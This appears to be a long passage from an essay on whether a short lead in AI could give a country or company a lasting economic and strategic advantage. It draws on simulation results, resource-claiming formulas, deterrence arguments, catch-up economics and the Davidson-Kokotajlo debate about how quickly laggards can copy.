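A technology gap of 1 pushes the deployment gap up until that push balances the force closing the deployment gap, at ρ/|λz|. A deployment gap of that size supports a technology gap β/|λx| times as large. The lead grows if this new technology gap is bigger than the original gap of 1. Multiplying the two fractions and rearranging gives the condition above.

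Suppose λx and λz are both −0.2, so that each gap would halve in about three and a half years on its own. If β and ρ are both 0.1, a technology gap of 1 supports a new one of only 0.25, and the lead disappears over time. If they are both 0.5, the same gap supports a new one of 6.25, and the lead widens even though the laggard copies just as quickly. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth, because there is no historical evidence on β or ρ for AI that can replace human workers. Sytsma lets β and ρ each vary from 0 to 1.

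In practice, hardware would probably run short before this loop had gone far. A shortage might seem to help the laggard, since the leader cannot use AI that it cannot run. But a richer leader can buy more hardware, which lets it use more AI, learn faster and become richer still. When hardware is scarce, investment is fast and technology does not reinforce itself, this loop widens the lead if

βμ > λx(λh + μ)

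The loop depends on heavy investment. If λx and λh are both −0.2 and β is 1 (the strongest learning effect in the model), μ has to exceed about 0.033, which means the leader must spend more than 3% of its GDP on AI infrastructure every year. Sytsma's range for μ runs from 0.003 to 0.1, or 0.3% to 10% of GDP a year. The low end is close to what the world spent on cloud computing in 2025, and the high end is something like a wartime mobilisation.

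Once the gap is large, the laggard cannot close it by saving a larger share of its output. If the leader produces a hundred times as much as the laggard and invests a tenth of that in hardware, it spends ten times the laggard's entire output on hardware every year.

### What the simulations found

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times, drawing the uncertain parameters at random from wide ranges. Each run covered 20 years, and the runs were split equally among four lengths of head start and two speeds of investment. The table gives the percentage of runs with each outcome.

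| Head start | Investment | Gap closes | Gap widens, but to less than 100-fold | Gap reaches 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | fast | 20.4% | 33.8% | 45.8% |
| 3 months | slow | 23.6% | 37.6% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | fast | 20.2% | 27.0% | 52.8% |
| 6 months | slow | 22.2% | 33.0% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | fast | 20.6% | 22.8% | 56.6% |
| 12 months | slow | 20.0% | 34.4% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | fast | 21.6% | 16.4% | 62.0% |
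| 24 months | slow | 20.2% | 21.4% | 58.4% |

The gap closes in 20% to 24% of runs, whatever the length of the head start. The head start determines the initial size of the gap, and the other parameters determine whether it then grows or shrinks. A longer head start does make a widening gap more likely to reach a hundredfold within twenty years, while slow investment makes this less likely.

In the middle column's runs, the leader is on average only about 30% richer than the laggard after twenty years, a milder gap than the word "divergence" suggests. The last column refers to income per person, so the leader's share of total output also depends on population. If the laggard had four times as many people, a hundredfold gap would give the leader 96% of the two blocs' total output.

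Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 (96%) had a positive λx. Another 80 reached it through reinvestment in hardware, and only two through the loop between technology and deployment alone. In a shorter essay on the model, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, the median time to a hundredfold gap is about 10 years with self-reinforcing technology and about 14.5 years without it.

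Sytsma then tested what a laggard could do to prevent this. In one policy, the laggard waits until the leader is five times as rich, then tries to slow the leader's research and limit its hardware, for example by restricting its supply of advanced chips. The strongest version of this policy kept the gap below a hundredfold until year 20 in 11.5% of the runs with self-reinforcing technology and 92.8% of the runs without it. Keeping the leader's AI out of other countries' markets was much less effective. Even the strongest version succeeded in only 0.8% and 19.3% of the runs, respectively. In general, starting earlier helped more than acting more forcefully later.

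Much of the difference between 11.5% and 92.8% comes from how the policy enters the model. The strongest version lowers λx by 0.06, but positive values of λx range up to 0.5, so in most runs with a positive λx the technology gap still widens by itself after the laggard has acted. A policy that stopped the leader's AI from speeding up its own research would presumably do better, if one exists. The 92.8% also comes from only about eighty runs. And a country already five times poorer than its rival may have little control over the rival's supplies.

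### How much the results depend on the assumptions

Sytsma drew λx uniformly from the range −0.30 to 0.50. Five eighths of that range is positive, and in this model a positive λx always widens the gap. About 62% of the runs therefore diverge because of an assumption about AI research, regardless of learning from use or investment in hardware. More than half of the remaining runs converge.

About 78% of runs with a positive λx reach a hundredfold gap within twenty years, compared with only about 5% of runs without one. The overall proportion therefore depends mainly on how likely one thinks it is that a technology lead reinforces itself. If the chance is one in ten, about 13% of runs in the model reach a hundredfold gap, and if it is one in two, about 42% do. Sytsma presents the simulations as showing what could happen under different assumptions, and the range of 39% to 62% is not a forecast.

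The upper limit of 0.5 for λx comes from a rough calculation. Sytsma starts from an estimate that automating AI research could make software progress about four times as fast. Sytsma then assumes that half of software progress counts towards the quality of technology in general, and that the laggard copies all but a quarter of the leader's extra progress. The result is about 0.53 a year.

But this is a steady rate, at which the logarithm of the technology gap rises by 0.53 every year. The model instead multiplies λx by the size of the gap, so a wider gap grows faster. The two rates match only when the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good as the laggard's, and beyond that point the model's gap grows faster than the calculation supports. Even at a steady 0.53 a year, the technology gap would reach a hundredfold in less than nine years, and the mismatch matters more for how far it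 widens after that.

In the model, the lead can keep widening forever. Each time the logarithm of the ratio between the two blocs doubles, the ratio is squared, so a lead of 2 to 1 becomes 4 to 1, then 16 to 1, 256 to 1 and 65,536 to 1. If the logarithm grows at 30% a year, each squaring takes a little over two years. No real technology could keep this up, but the equations describe only differences between the blocs, not their levels of technology, so they cannot represent a leader that runs out of things to invent.

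Sytsma acknowledges a related problem in a note: catching up might get easier as the gap grows, because a laggard that is very far behind has more to copy. If so, fewer runs would diverge, and the others would settle at "a very large, but finite, gap". The size of that gap depends on how quickly catching up gets easier. Suppose x, the natural log of the ratio between the leader's and the laggard's technology levels, changes by 0.3x − cx² a year and so settles at 0.3/c. If c is 0.03, the leader ends up about 22,000 times ahead, and if c is 0.1, only about 20 times ahead.

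The model also leaves out trade between the blocs and the role of other countries, and most of Davidson's objections depend on these. Sytsma notes that trade might spread the leader's technology, or might make the laggard rich enough on imported AI that it never tries to develop its own.

### How a lead can widen for decades and still close

Sytsma's runs stop after twenty years, when many of the gaps are still growing. The argument that leads fade is about what happens after the leader's technology stops improving, which might be in year 25 or year 500. A gap can widen until then and close afterward.

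If the leader's technology is a hundred times as good as the laggard's when it reaches the ceiling, the laggard needs between six and seven doublings to catch up. At one doubling every five years, that takes about 33 years.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) models a similar situation in which a treaty, rather than physics, stops the leader. With the model's illustrative numbers, a laggard six months behind needs twelve months to catch up, because it has less left to copy as the gap closes.

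Kokotajlo expects leads to widen much faster than Davidson does. In the discussion below the Forethought essay, he argues that even a country as small as Israel might produce more than half of world output if it were six months ahead at the right moment and nobody attacked or blockaded it. But he adds that the country would at some point have to use this advantage to conquer territory or claim resources in space, "otherwise the rest of the globe will eventually catch up".

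Sytsma's definition also allows for this, since it refers only to strategic timescales. A gap that closed after forty years would be decisive for every government in office during those years.

A richer bloc could keep reinvesting in hardware after technological progress had ended, building more data centres and factories even though everyone had the same designs. But these need land, materials and power. A leader could keep its lead in hardware if it had used its richest years to buy or claim more of these resources. Otherwise, it would reach the limits of what it held while the laggards could still expand.

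## The case that a temporary lead can secure a permanent share

People who hold the third position can accept that a lead in technology fades at maturity, when shares of output follow shares of resources. But they argue that the leader may have gained more resources by then.

Davidson argues near the end of his essay for Forethought that a country could use a temporary lead to take control of unclaimed resources, such as the high seas and, above all, the sunlight that misses Earth. He thinks a country that took the whole Solar System could plausibly go on to control everything beyond it.

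*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives Russia as a precedent. Russia expanded its territory fifty-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly through better military technology, and MacAskill and Moorhouse attribute much of the modern state's power to that land. Russia took the land from people who already lived on it, whereas an asteroid would have no inhabitants. The land has also not made Russia a large economy. If the third position is right, holdings like these matter most once technology has converged.

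### Claiming in proportion to output

Davidson argues that a leader can make its present share of output permanent by taking new resources in proportion to that share. Davidson also claims that the leader can enlarge its share, so that a country with 60% of world output ends up with more than 90% of the Solar System. This second claim is much harder to defend. It requires a winner-takes-all dynamic, and Davidson does not try to settle whether one exists.

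The modest claim depends on how little of the Sun's light reaches Earth. Seen from the Sun, Earth is a disc with a radius r of 6,371 kilometres. By the time sunlight has travelled the distance d to Earth, about 150 million kilometres, it has spread over a sphere of that radius. Dividing the area of the disc by the area of the sphere gives

πr² / 4πd² = r² / 4d² ≈ 1 / 2.2 billion

Count the sunlight that reaches Earth as one unit, so that the Sun's whole output is 2.2 billion units. In the earlier example of two economies that never copy each other, the leader holds 40% of the territory on Earth but produces 99.5% of output in year 10. If it claims 99.5% of the remaining sunlight and the laggard claims 0.5%, then

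leader's final share = (0.4 + 0.995 × 2.2 billion) / 2.2 billion ≈ 99.5%

Without the claim, the leader's share would have fallen to 40% by year 20. The 0.4 in the formula hardly matters, because the leader could give the laggard all its land on Earth and the leader's share would change by less than one part in a billion. This calculation treats output at maturity as proportional to energy, but Davidson notes that raw materials might run short before energy does.

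The laggard would still gain a great deal, because its 0.5% of the Sun's output is 11 million times all the sunlight that reaches Earth. MacAskill and Moorhouse similarly argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that a country could come to dominate the others this way without ever making them poorer in absolute terms. A government that cared only about its citizens' living standards might not object, but one that worried about what a neighbour 200 times as powerful might do later would have reason to object.

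The result also depends on when the actors make their claims. In the example, a proportional division midway through year 19 would give the leader 90% instead of 99.5%. If all countries agreed to claim nothing until the laggard had caught up, the leader would get 40%. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), another essay by MacAskill, proposes such delays. For example, restrictions on taking space resources might begin only once an intelligence explosion was under way or the space economy had reached 1% of the size of Earth's.

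Some ways of allocating resources would make claims roughly proportional to output, though no law of nature requires this. MacAskill considers two for distant star systems in *Persistent Path-Dependence*, his earlier essay for Forethought. Under "finders keepers", the groups with the most power when settlement begins would take most of the systems. In an auction, the richest bidders would. But if the organisers divided the auction's proceeds equally among the world's people, laggards could use their share to bid.

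### When both actors draw on one pool

A head start can enlarge the leader's share if both actors take resources from the same pool. Suppose each begins with one unit of collecting capacity, such as solar collectors and the factories that build more of them. Capacity doubles every T years for both, but the leader starts τ years earlier. Each keeps whatever it reaches first until nothing is left. At time t after the leader's start, their holdings are

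leader: 2^(t/T)

laggard: 2^((t − τ)/T)

The leader always has 2^(τ/T) times as much as the laggard, including at the moment the pool runs out. Its final share is therefore

leader's share = 1 / (1 + 2^(−τ/T))

| Head start, in doublings (τ/T) | Leader's final share | Head start if capacity doubles yearly | Head start if capacity doubles monthly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | none | none |
| 1 | 67% | 1 year | 1 month |
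| 3.3 | 91% | 3.3 years | 3.3 months |
| 6 | 98.5% | 6 years | 6 months |
| 10 | 99.9% | 10 years | 10 months |

The formula does not include the size of the pool, because a pool twice as large takes one more doubling to exhaust and the actors divide it in the same ratio. If each actor instead owned a separate territory, the same head start would have no lasting effect, because the laggard would eventually fill all of its own territory.

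The difference is even larger under hyperbolic growth. In the example with separate territories, the leader finished with 40%. Suppose instead that there is no border, and each economy takes land as it needs it from a common area that can support a total output of 1,000. The leader's output reaches 998 shortly before year 10, when the laggard's is still 2, and no land is left. The leader finishes with 99.8%, although both economies have the same growth laws and starting sizes as before.

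The formula also partly answers Davidson's question about the country with 60% of world output. If everyone began collecting on the same day, with capacity in proportion to output, that country would get 60% of the pool. To get 90%, it would need nine times the others' combined capacity instead of one and a half times. A head start of about 2.6 doublings would provide that sixfold increase.

The weakest assumption here is that both actors double their capacity equally fast. Suppose each starts with collectors that gather as much sunlight as reaches Earth, which is about 31 doublings below the Sun's total output. The leader starts ten years early and doubles its capacity every year. If the laggard doubled at the same rate, the leader would secure 99.9% of the sunlight. But if the laggard learns from the leader's designs and doubles every eight months, it catches up 30 years after the leader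 started, just as the last sunlight is claimed, and each finishes with half.

A laggard can also catch up by starting on a larger scale. The essay *3 stages of competition for the long term future* estimates that a leader's first collectors would multiply about eightyfold in four years. If the leader started with $500 million, a laggard that noticed four years later would have to spend $40 billion to match it. Several governments could afford that, but the essay adds that they might not be able to build and launch so much equipment in time.

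In a comment on that essay, Davidson asks whether space itself gives the first mover any advantage beyond that of ordinary superexponential growth. He guesses that growth on Earth alone would be enough to give a leader a decisive strategic advantage. But an advantage won that way would fade at maturity unless the leader used it to gain resources, and most land on Earth already has an owner. Space matters to the third position mainly because so much of it is still unclaimed, though whether anyone could claim it in practice is a separate question.

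A shared pool of resources gives everyone a reason to hurry. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* describes a free-for-all in which people keep whatever they can grab and defend, so they race to claim as much as they can. Another commenter on *3 stages of competition for the long term future* argues that no group with the necessary technology would wait even a year to start, because such a delay would be decisive. If so, a leader can get a long head start only if the others lack the technology or the money, or fail to notice what the leader is doing.

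### Buying, conquering and holding others back

A leader could also buy land and materials while its technology was still scarce. The obstacle today is money. By Davidson's figures, a buyer spending $1 trillion a year would take two centuries to acquire half of the world's physical capital at constant prices. A leader at the peak of its dominance could easily afford such purchases.

By then, the main obstacle would be the owners' consent. Owners who foresaw the land's later value would hold out for more, and a government could forbid sales to foreigners. The price would also depend on competition among the buyers. Davidson expects AI to be most valuable when combined with factories, raw materials and human manual labour, most of which are outside the United States. If several American AI companies competed for them, he writes, the foreign owners might capture most of the gains. A company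 with a monopoly could keep most of the gains and use them to buy the owners out.

Conquest, which Kokotajlo names as the alternative to claiming space, would not require consent. Nuclear weapons are the main obstacle. America produces about twelve times as much as Russia and still cannot safely take Russian land. The political scientist James Fearon argues in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that advanced AI would not change this. An attacker could not test a disarming first strike under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random and keep its command systems off any network. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* takes a similar view even of superintelligent AI, at least in its early stages.

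Nuclear deterrence would not protect everyone. The nine nuclear-armed states hold only about 30% of the world's land outside Antarctica, and most other countries would have to depend on a nuclear-armed ally or on the leader's restraint. Fearon's argument is also harder to apply to a leader that has been hundreds of times ahead for a decade, because nobody knows what weapons or defences it might have by then. And a state's threat of nuclear war is more believable over its own cities than over an uninhabited asteroid, so unclaimed resources are an easier target than a neighbour's territory.

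The last route is to keep laggards below the frontier indefinitely, through export controls, sabotage or an imposed treaty. This would preserve the leader's advantage in A, so the leader would not need more land or energy. But the restrictions could never lapse for long. If each period of control had a 90% chance of leading to another, the chance of ten successive renewals would be only 35%.

In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, published by Forethought, MacAskill describes how a ruling group might escape this problem. A government that was secure for ten years could use that time to make itself secure for another twenty, then another forty, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Whether it works depends on how fast the risk of losing control falls. If that risk were 10% in the first period and halved in each later one, the government would have about an 81% chance of never losing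 control. MacAskill has a world government in mind. A single country trying to hold back laggards that still had their own armies and laboratories would probably face higher risks at the start.

### Why laggards might act early

All these routes take time, and a laggard that foresaw the outcome would have reason to resist while it still could. MacAskill and Moorhouse think clear international rules would help. If an exclusive claim to space resources plainly broke international law, other countries would be more likely to step in before the leader became too strong.

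Early resistance could mean war. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash ask whether states might fight to secure the advantages of advanced AI or to deny them to rivals. A later version of their paper, published by RAND and quoted in the newsletter Import AI, concludes that an attack is most likely when leaders expect explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect "durable first-mover advantages". Those are roughly the beliefs that make the third position plausible, so the more widely governments accepted it, the more dangerous it would be for a leading state to act on it. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller argues that a state might attack because it feared losing its nuclear deterrent, whether or not its rival could really neutralise it.

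Sabotage is a milder option. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, assess a proposal called "mutually assured AI malfunction", under which rivals would sabotage any state's bid to dominate the world through AI. But *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* points out that there is no obvious threshold at which a laggard should attack, and that intelligence about a rival's progress would probably be too unreliable to justify starting a war.

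Exponential growth makes it even harder for a laggard to time its response. When the actors have claimed 1% of a common pool, fewer than seven doublings remain before it runs out. That leaves a laggard more than six years to respond if claims double every year, but less than seven months if they double every month. A government that waited until the leader's share of the total looked alarming would therefore have very little time, but acting much earlier would require it to justify a confrontation when the leader had only a few solar collectors.

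Laggards could also bargain, and their position would be strongest early in an intelligence explosion. In *How to Make the Future Better*, published by Forethought, MacAskill notes that Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan control essential or nearly essential parts of the supply chain for advanced chips. This would give them substantial bargaining power, which they could in principle use to demand a guaranteed share of future resources in return for continued supplies. Once the leader could make everything itself, they would have much less to offer.

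A leader might agree to share because the total would be so large. MacAskill argues that 80% of a very large pie is much better than an 80% chance of the whole pie and a 20% chance of nothing. The expected share is the same, so his argument depends on the last fifth being worth proportionally less to the leader than the rest. That seems likely for a government interested mainly in prosperity, since 80% of the Sun's output is about 1.8 billion times the sunlight that reaches Earth. It is less likely for a government that wants to be certain no rival can ever challenge it.

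Any such bargain would need a promise that still held after the leader became overwhelmingly strong. In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill suggests that two countries could build a treaty into all their military and police AI, if each could verify what the other's systems would do. A credible promise could also help a leader take more. Davidson suggests that rivals might let the United States claim most of the new resources if it could guarantee not to infringe on their sovereignty. Rivals who foresaw the outcome would then accept a small permanent share in return for safety at home.

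### Whether a leader would act as one

American companies make their own decisions, and Davidson doubts that America could easily stop them from selling technology abroad. Claiming resources would take less coordination. If companies could keep whatever they reached first, American firms would claim asteroids for profit, even without a plan for national dominance, and their claims would add up.

The same search for profit could shorten the leader's head start. If American firms began selling self-replicating mining robots abroad one doubling time after the first American launch, the leader's share under the common-pool formula would be 67%, no matter how many years the buyers' own engineers lagged behind. Davidson also expects most manufacturing after the arrival of human-level AI to take place outside America, because most factories and workers are there. The first generation of advanced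 robots would then be spread around the world and could build the next generation locally, giving many countries the equipment to make their own claims.

A leader might also choose not to press its advantage. Avi Parrack, a researcher who used to work at Forethought, said in a podcast it released in November 2026 that he expects the United States to build the capability to dominate space but hold back from using it. Officials might fear a nuclear crisis, for example. How much of its share a leader would lose by hesitating would depend on how fast the laggards were preparing. With a head start of ten doublings, a leader that began collecting at once would end up with 99.9% of a common pool, while one that waited for seven of those doublings would get 89%.

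## How fast laggards can copy a leader that is speeding up

A laggard that keeps copying with the same delay falls further behind when the leader speeds up. Suppose the leader's technology doubles every thirty years and the laggard is fifteen years behind. The leader is half a doubling ahead, so its technology is 1.4 times as good. If the leader starts doubling every year, the laggard must cut its lag from fifteen years to six months just to keep that ratio.

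Davidson writes in his Forethought essay that he is least certain about the speed of copying. Sytsma's RAND model includes this speed in the parameter that determines whether a technology gap closes by itself. Economists have studied copying between countries for decades, but never with a leader that doubles its technology every year.

### The advantage of being behind

The economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron argued in 1952 that backward countries have an advantage, because they can use what others have already discovered. Abramovitz (1986), in *Catching Up, Forging Ahead, and Falling Behind*, explains this advantage by looking at how countries replace old machines. When the leading country scraps a machine that was the best available twenty years ago, it gains twenty years of technical progress. A laggard may scrap a machine of the same age whose design was already thirty years out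 of date when new. If it buys the latest model, it gains fifty years of progress. These jumps get smaller as the laggard approaches the leader, so catching up tends to slow.

But countries are usually backward for a reason, and the reason may also keep them from using new machines well. Abramovitz calls what they need to use them well "social capability", which includes education, experience in running large firms, banks that can finance them, and markets open to newcomers. A country can grow fastest when it is "technologically backward but socially advanced", as much of Western Europe and Japan were after the Second World War. Abramovitz admits that nobody knows exactly what social capability is or how to measure it.

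Nelson and Phelps (1966), in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*, put the advantage of backwardness into an equation. Let T be the best technology anyone knows and A the technology a laggard actually uses. The laggard's technology improves in proportion to the distance between them:

change in A per year = c × (T − A)

Here c is the copying rate. Nelson and Phelps expect it to be higher where people are better educated, and they note that more educated American farmers adopted profitable new methods earlier.

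Suppose T grows at a constant rate g. If A grows more slowly than T, the distance widens and A speeds up. If A grows faster, the distance narrows and A slows down. In the long run A therefore also grows at g, which means that it improves by gA a year. Setting gA equal to c(T − A) and rearranging gives

T / A = 1 + g/c

The lag is the time it takes T to grow by this factor, which is ln(1 + g/c)/g. The table shows the effect of a hundredfold speedup in invention, with and without a matching speedup in copying. Rates compound continuously, so 200% a year means roughly sevenfold growth each year.

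| Frontier growth (g) | Copying rate (c) | Frontier ÷ laggard | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | 2% a year | 2 | 35 years |
| 200% a year | 2% a year | 101 | 2.3 years |
| 200% a year | 200% a year | 2 | 4 months |
| none | 2% a year | approaches 1 | none |

If only invention speeds up, the laggard's lag falls from 35 years to 2.3, but the leader's technology goes from twice as good as the laggard's to 101 times as good. If copying speeds up equally, the ratio stays at two. If the frontier stops moving, the gap disappears at any positive copying rate. Nelson and Phelps derived this last result for a stagnant economy, but it also applies to one that has reached technological maturity.

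A very large gap need not take much longer to close than a small one. If the copying rate is 2% a year and the frontier has stopped moving, a laggard at half the leader's level needs about 80 years to reach 90% of it, and a laggard at a hundredth of the leader's level needs about 115 years. But the equation underestimates the time for countries far behind, because it gives them the same copying rate as everyone else.

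### Equal growth rates with unequal levels

Howitt and Mayer-Foulkes (2004), in *R&D, Implementation and Stagnation*, drop that assumption. They argue that a country cannot simply copy foreign technology, because much of the knowledge is unwritten and engineers have to adapt the technology to local conditions, which is itself a kind of invention. This work requires more skill as the frontier advances, but the skills a country can teach depend on the technology it already uses. A country far behind therefore gains more from each successful adoption but succeeds less often.

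In their model, a parameter μ, which they call competitiveness, combines the quality of a country's education with its incentives to save and innovate. If μ is at least as high as the frontier's growth rate g, the country eventually grows at g too, and its productivity settles at this fraction of the frontier:

a = (1 + g)(1 − g/μ)

If μ is lower than g, the country grows only at the rate μ, and its productivity relative to the frontier falls towards zero.

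If each period of the model is a year and μ is 4%, the country settles at 51% of the frontier's productivity when the frontier grows at 2% a year, and at 26% when it grows at 3%. If the frontier grows at 5%, the country falls behind without limit, even though its schools and policies are as good as before and its own growth is 4%, up from 2% in the first case.

Howitt and Mayer-Foulkes use this to explain why incomes have diverged since the mid-nineteenth century, as research in the leading countries became more scientific and moved into laboratories. Countries with enough skills to do such research grew at the frontier's rate. Some that could only adapt other people's technology eventually grew at the same rate, but from a lower level. The least competitive grew more slowly. Average income in the richest group of countries was 3 times that in the poorest in 1820 and 19 times in 1998, according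 to figures they take from the historian Angus Maddison. In their model, some countries can join the leading group if they raise their skills soon after the frontier speeds up, but if they wait, they may fail even if they then adopt the leaders' policies.

When economists in this tradition say that countries converge, they often mean only that their growth rates become equal. A country that stays at 51% of the leader's productivity has converged in that sense. If the leader held 40% of the world's resources and everyone else produced half as much per unit of resources, the leader would have 57% of world output for as long as those conditions held.

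At maturity the frontier stops growing, so g is zero and the formula gives a = 1 for every country whose μ is above zero. Even the countries that had fallen behind catch up, though slowly. With μ at 4% a year, a country that starts at 1% of the frontier's level needs about 170 years to reach 90%.

### How quickly countries have caught up

Abramovitz compared productivity in sixteen industrialised countries between 1870 and 1979. The rank correlation between initial productivity and later growth was −0.97, where −1 would mean that countries that started lower always grew faster. The correlation was −0.59 from 1870 to 1913 and −0.92 from 1950 to 1979, but +0.48 from 1938 to 1950, when the countries already ahead tended to grow faster. All sixteen were rich by the time Abramovitz studied them, so the sample left out countries that had tried to catch up and failed.

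A broader sample of 84 countries gives a very different result. Mendez's (2026) tutorial, *Beta and Sigma Convergence Across Countries*, found almost no relationship between a country's income in 1960 and how fast it grew over the next six decades. Since 2000 the poorer countries have grown faster on average, but only enough to close 0.36% of the income gap each year. At that rate, closing half of it would take about 190 years. Mendez also reports a 91% rise in the dispersion of incomes. Dispersion can rise even when poorer countries grow faster on average, because individual countries may still drift apart.

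Even this slow catch-up is in doubt. Patel, Sandefur and Subramanian announced a new era of convergence in 2021, but in January 2026 they published an article titled *We Were Wrong About Convergence*. Lee (2026) argues in *Global Economic Convergence Is Stalling* that the United States is pulling further ahead of nearly every other country. Part of the observed convergence also comes from rich countries slipping back rather than from laggards copying successfully. Imam (2026) finds in *Convergence from Above* that countries above their predicted path later grow more slowly, sometimes after a banking crisis or the loss of a leading position.

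Copying has therefore been fast among countries with similar skills and institutions, and slow or absent elsewhere. A rival such as China or Germany might keep up with an AI leader while most poor countries would not. But all this evidence comes from periods when the technological frontier moved slowly enough for people to follow it.

### Whether AI speeds up copying as well as invention

Davidson expects technology to keep leaking from the leader unless its government makes a large effort to stop it. In his Forethought essay, he gives the example of o1, an OpenAI model that gave better answers when it had more computing power to reason with. He thinks the graph of this relationship in OpenAI's announcement made similar models much easier for others to build. The Chinese company DeepSeek then copied and improved on American training methods for its R1 model. Customers can also train another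 model on an AI system's answers, or take apart a robot they have bought.

Davidson also argues that a ban on selling AI services abroad would cost American companies a large part of their revenue and might hand their customers to Chinese competitors. Without a ban, German workers would learn from American AI how to build advanced robots with German machines. Much of the new machinery would then be outside the leading country, where it would be very hard to keep secret.

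In the discussion below the Forethought essay, Kokotajlo objects that people copy at human speed. Suppose AI makes the leader's research and industry move a hundred times faster. Foreign engineers would still need months or years to take a new product apart, understand it and set up their own production. In six months, the leader would make fifty years' worth of ordinary progress, and Kokotajlo compares the resulting military advantage to a fifty-year lead in the past. Some of the leader's products would be too complicated for people to understand or too difficult for them to manufacture. Foreign engineers might eventually reproduce the rest, but only after the leader had replaced those products with better ones.

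He adds that leaks would become rarer, because once AI systems do the sensitive work, no human employee would know the secrets and a foreign government would have nobody to recruit. Davidson agrees that spying and hacking would decline, but suspects they account for only a small part of diffusion today, compared with selling and publishing.

Davidson also questions whether AI would speed up invention more than copying. An engineer who copies a product has to solve the same problem as its inventor, but has the finished product as a clue. If AI makes the inventor a hundred times faster, it should speed up the copier at least as much.

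Kokotajlo and Davidson turned out to have different laggards in mind. Kokotajlo was comparing a leader that had superintelligent AI with foreign engineers who had none. Davidson was imagining that America got superintelligent AI first, China got it six months later, and Europe used AI from both. Kokotajlo accepted that copying would speed up almost a hundredfold if countries such as Germany and Brazil had AI workers as good as the leader's. The remaining question was how useful slightly older AI would be.

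Kokotajlo answered with *AI 2027*, a scenario he helped write. In it, when AI makes the leader's software research a hundred times faster, a project six months behind does not yet have AI as good as the best human researchers. Davidson estimated that a six-month lead in such a scenario would mean about a millionfold difference in effective compute, which combines the amount of computing power with software efficiency. He compared this to having a thousand times as many researchers, each thinking four times as fast and much more capable. He conceded that on those assumptions a Germany that relied on Chinese AI might well copy too slowly.

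A laggard might instead rent the leader's own AI. Davidson thinks this would depend on how the leader's AI industry was organised:

- If two American developers were neck and neck, competition might let German firms buy AI for almost any task, including the copying of American products.
- If a single developer sold AI to other companies and made no products itself, it would still profit from selling to the copiers. The American government would have to step in to protect the firms whose products they copied.
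- If a single developer also invented and sold the new products, it would have a strong reason to refuse.

Kokotajlo expects the third case, or something close to it. He thinks the leading company would keep its best AI for itself, sell only the second best, and turn away any customer who might become a rival.

They also disagree about how much foreign-owned factories would benefit the countries that host them. Davidson points out that Germany could tax whatever American firms produced on German soil. A host country can do this only while it is strong enough to enforce the tax, however, and Kokotajlo replies that European colonisers built many factories, mines and railways in Africa, America and India and still dominated those places.

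Davidson and Kokotajlo ended up agreeing on more than their opening positions suggested. Both think that laggards with comparable AI could copy quickly and would eventually catch up if nobody interfered. Davidson's most important point is that an intelligence explosion must end at some point, after which a laggard six months behind would soon have AI about as good as the leader's. If factories and robots still had many years of growth left, a laggard like Germany could then use its AI to catch up in those too.

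Kokotajlo accepts this reasoning but doubts that the growth would take so long. He expects the intelligence explosion and the industrial explosion to overlap, so the leader would already have more than half of the world's useful productive capacity when the laggards' AI caught up. The leader could then stop trading with the laggards and outgrow them. Davidson agrees that a leader in that position could outgrow the world, but he is less confident that factories and robots would double in under three months so soon after the intelligence explosion.

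How quickly a leader must double its productive capacity to match the rest of the world depends heavily on its starting share. If other countries don't grow, a country with a quarter of the world's capacity has to triple its own. To do that in six months, it must double its capacity about every four months. A country with 5% has to grow nineteenfold, which means doubling about every six weeks. So for even a country like Israel to outgrow the world, as Kokotajlo claims it could, its industry would have to grow much faster than America's would to do the same.

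Kokotajlo also expects a company or country with superintelligent AI to use its few months' lead to slow its rivals down, through political manoeuvres or new weapons. Davidson thinks Kokotajlo's strongest argument is that a leader might keep rivals from advanced AI for years, for example by sabotage, though a leader that had to do this would no longer be relying on its rivals to copy slowly.

### Leads in ideas and leads in time

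Kokotajlo (2019) had made a similar argument six years earlier, in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, and later found a mistake in it. He considered a future like the Industrial Revolution but ten to a hundred times faster, with many competing AI projects. He argued that a thirty-year lead in technology would have let a great power of the industrial era conquer the world. The best warships of 1850, for example, were obsolete by 1860. A lead of three years should therefore be enough at ten times the speed, and about four months at a hundred times. Leads of that length are common in the technology industry.

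He thought a project could keep such a lead because leaks and spying would not become ten to a hundred times faster. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still took four more years to build an atomic bomb. In his simple model, every project can use all public ideas and its own secret ones. The project with the most secret ideas makes the fastest progress and adds to its secrets faster than the others, even if their combined research is larger. He gave at least a 30% chance that one project would gain the ability to take over the world.

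In his later *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage), Kokotajlo wrote that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose a leader has 300 more ideas than a laggard that gains 100 a year. The leader is three years ahead. If everyone's research becomes ten times faster, the laggard gains 1,000 ideas a year and catches up in less than four months. To stay three years ahead, the leader would need 3,000 secret ideas.

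Kokotajlo explains the point with two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the second car still passes every point three seconds after the first. This is what happens if both projects keep all their discoveries secret. In a second case, 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, which he compares to a strong wind pushing both cars forward. The distance still grows slightly, but the lead in seconds becomes much smaller.

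He concluded that holding a three-year lead through such a transition would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead into a thirty-year one during the twentieth century. He still believed that a lead of a few months to three years would be decisive and that such leads were common, but he gave up the argument that a leader could probably keep one. In the comments, he added that slow leaks might still help the leader, though he did not know whether they would help enough.

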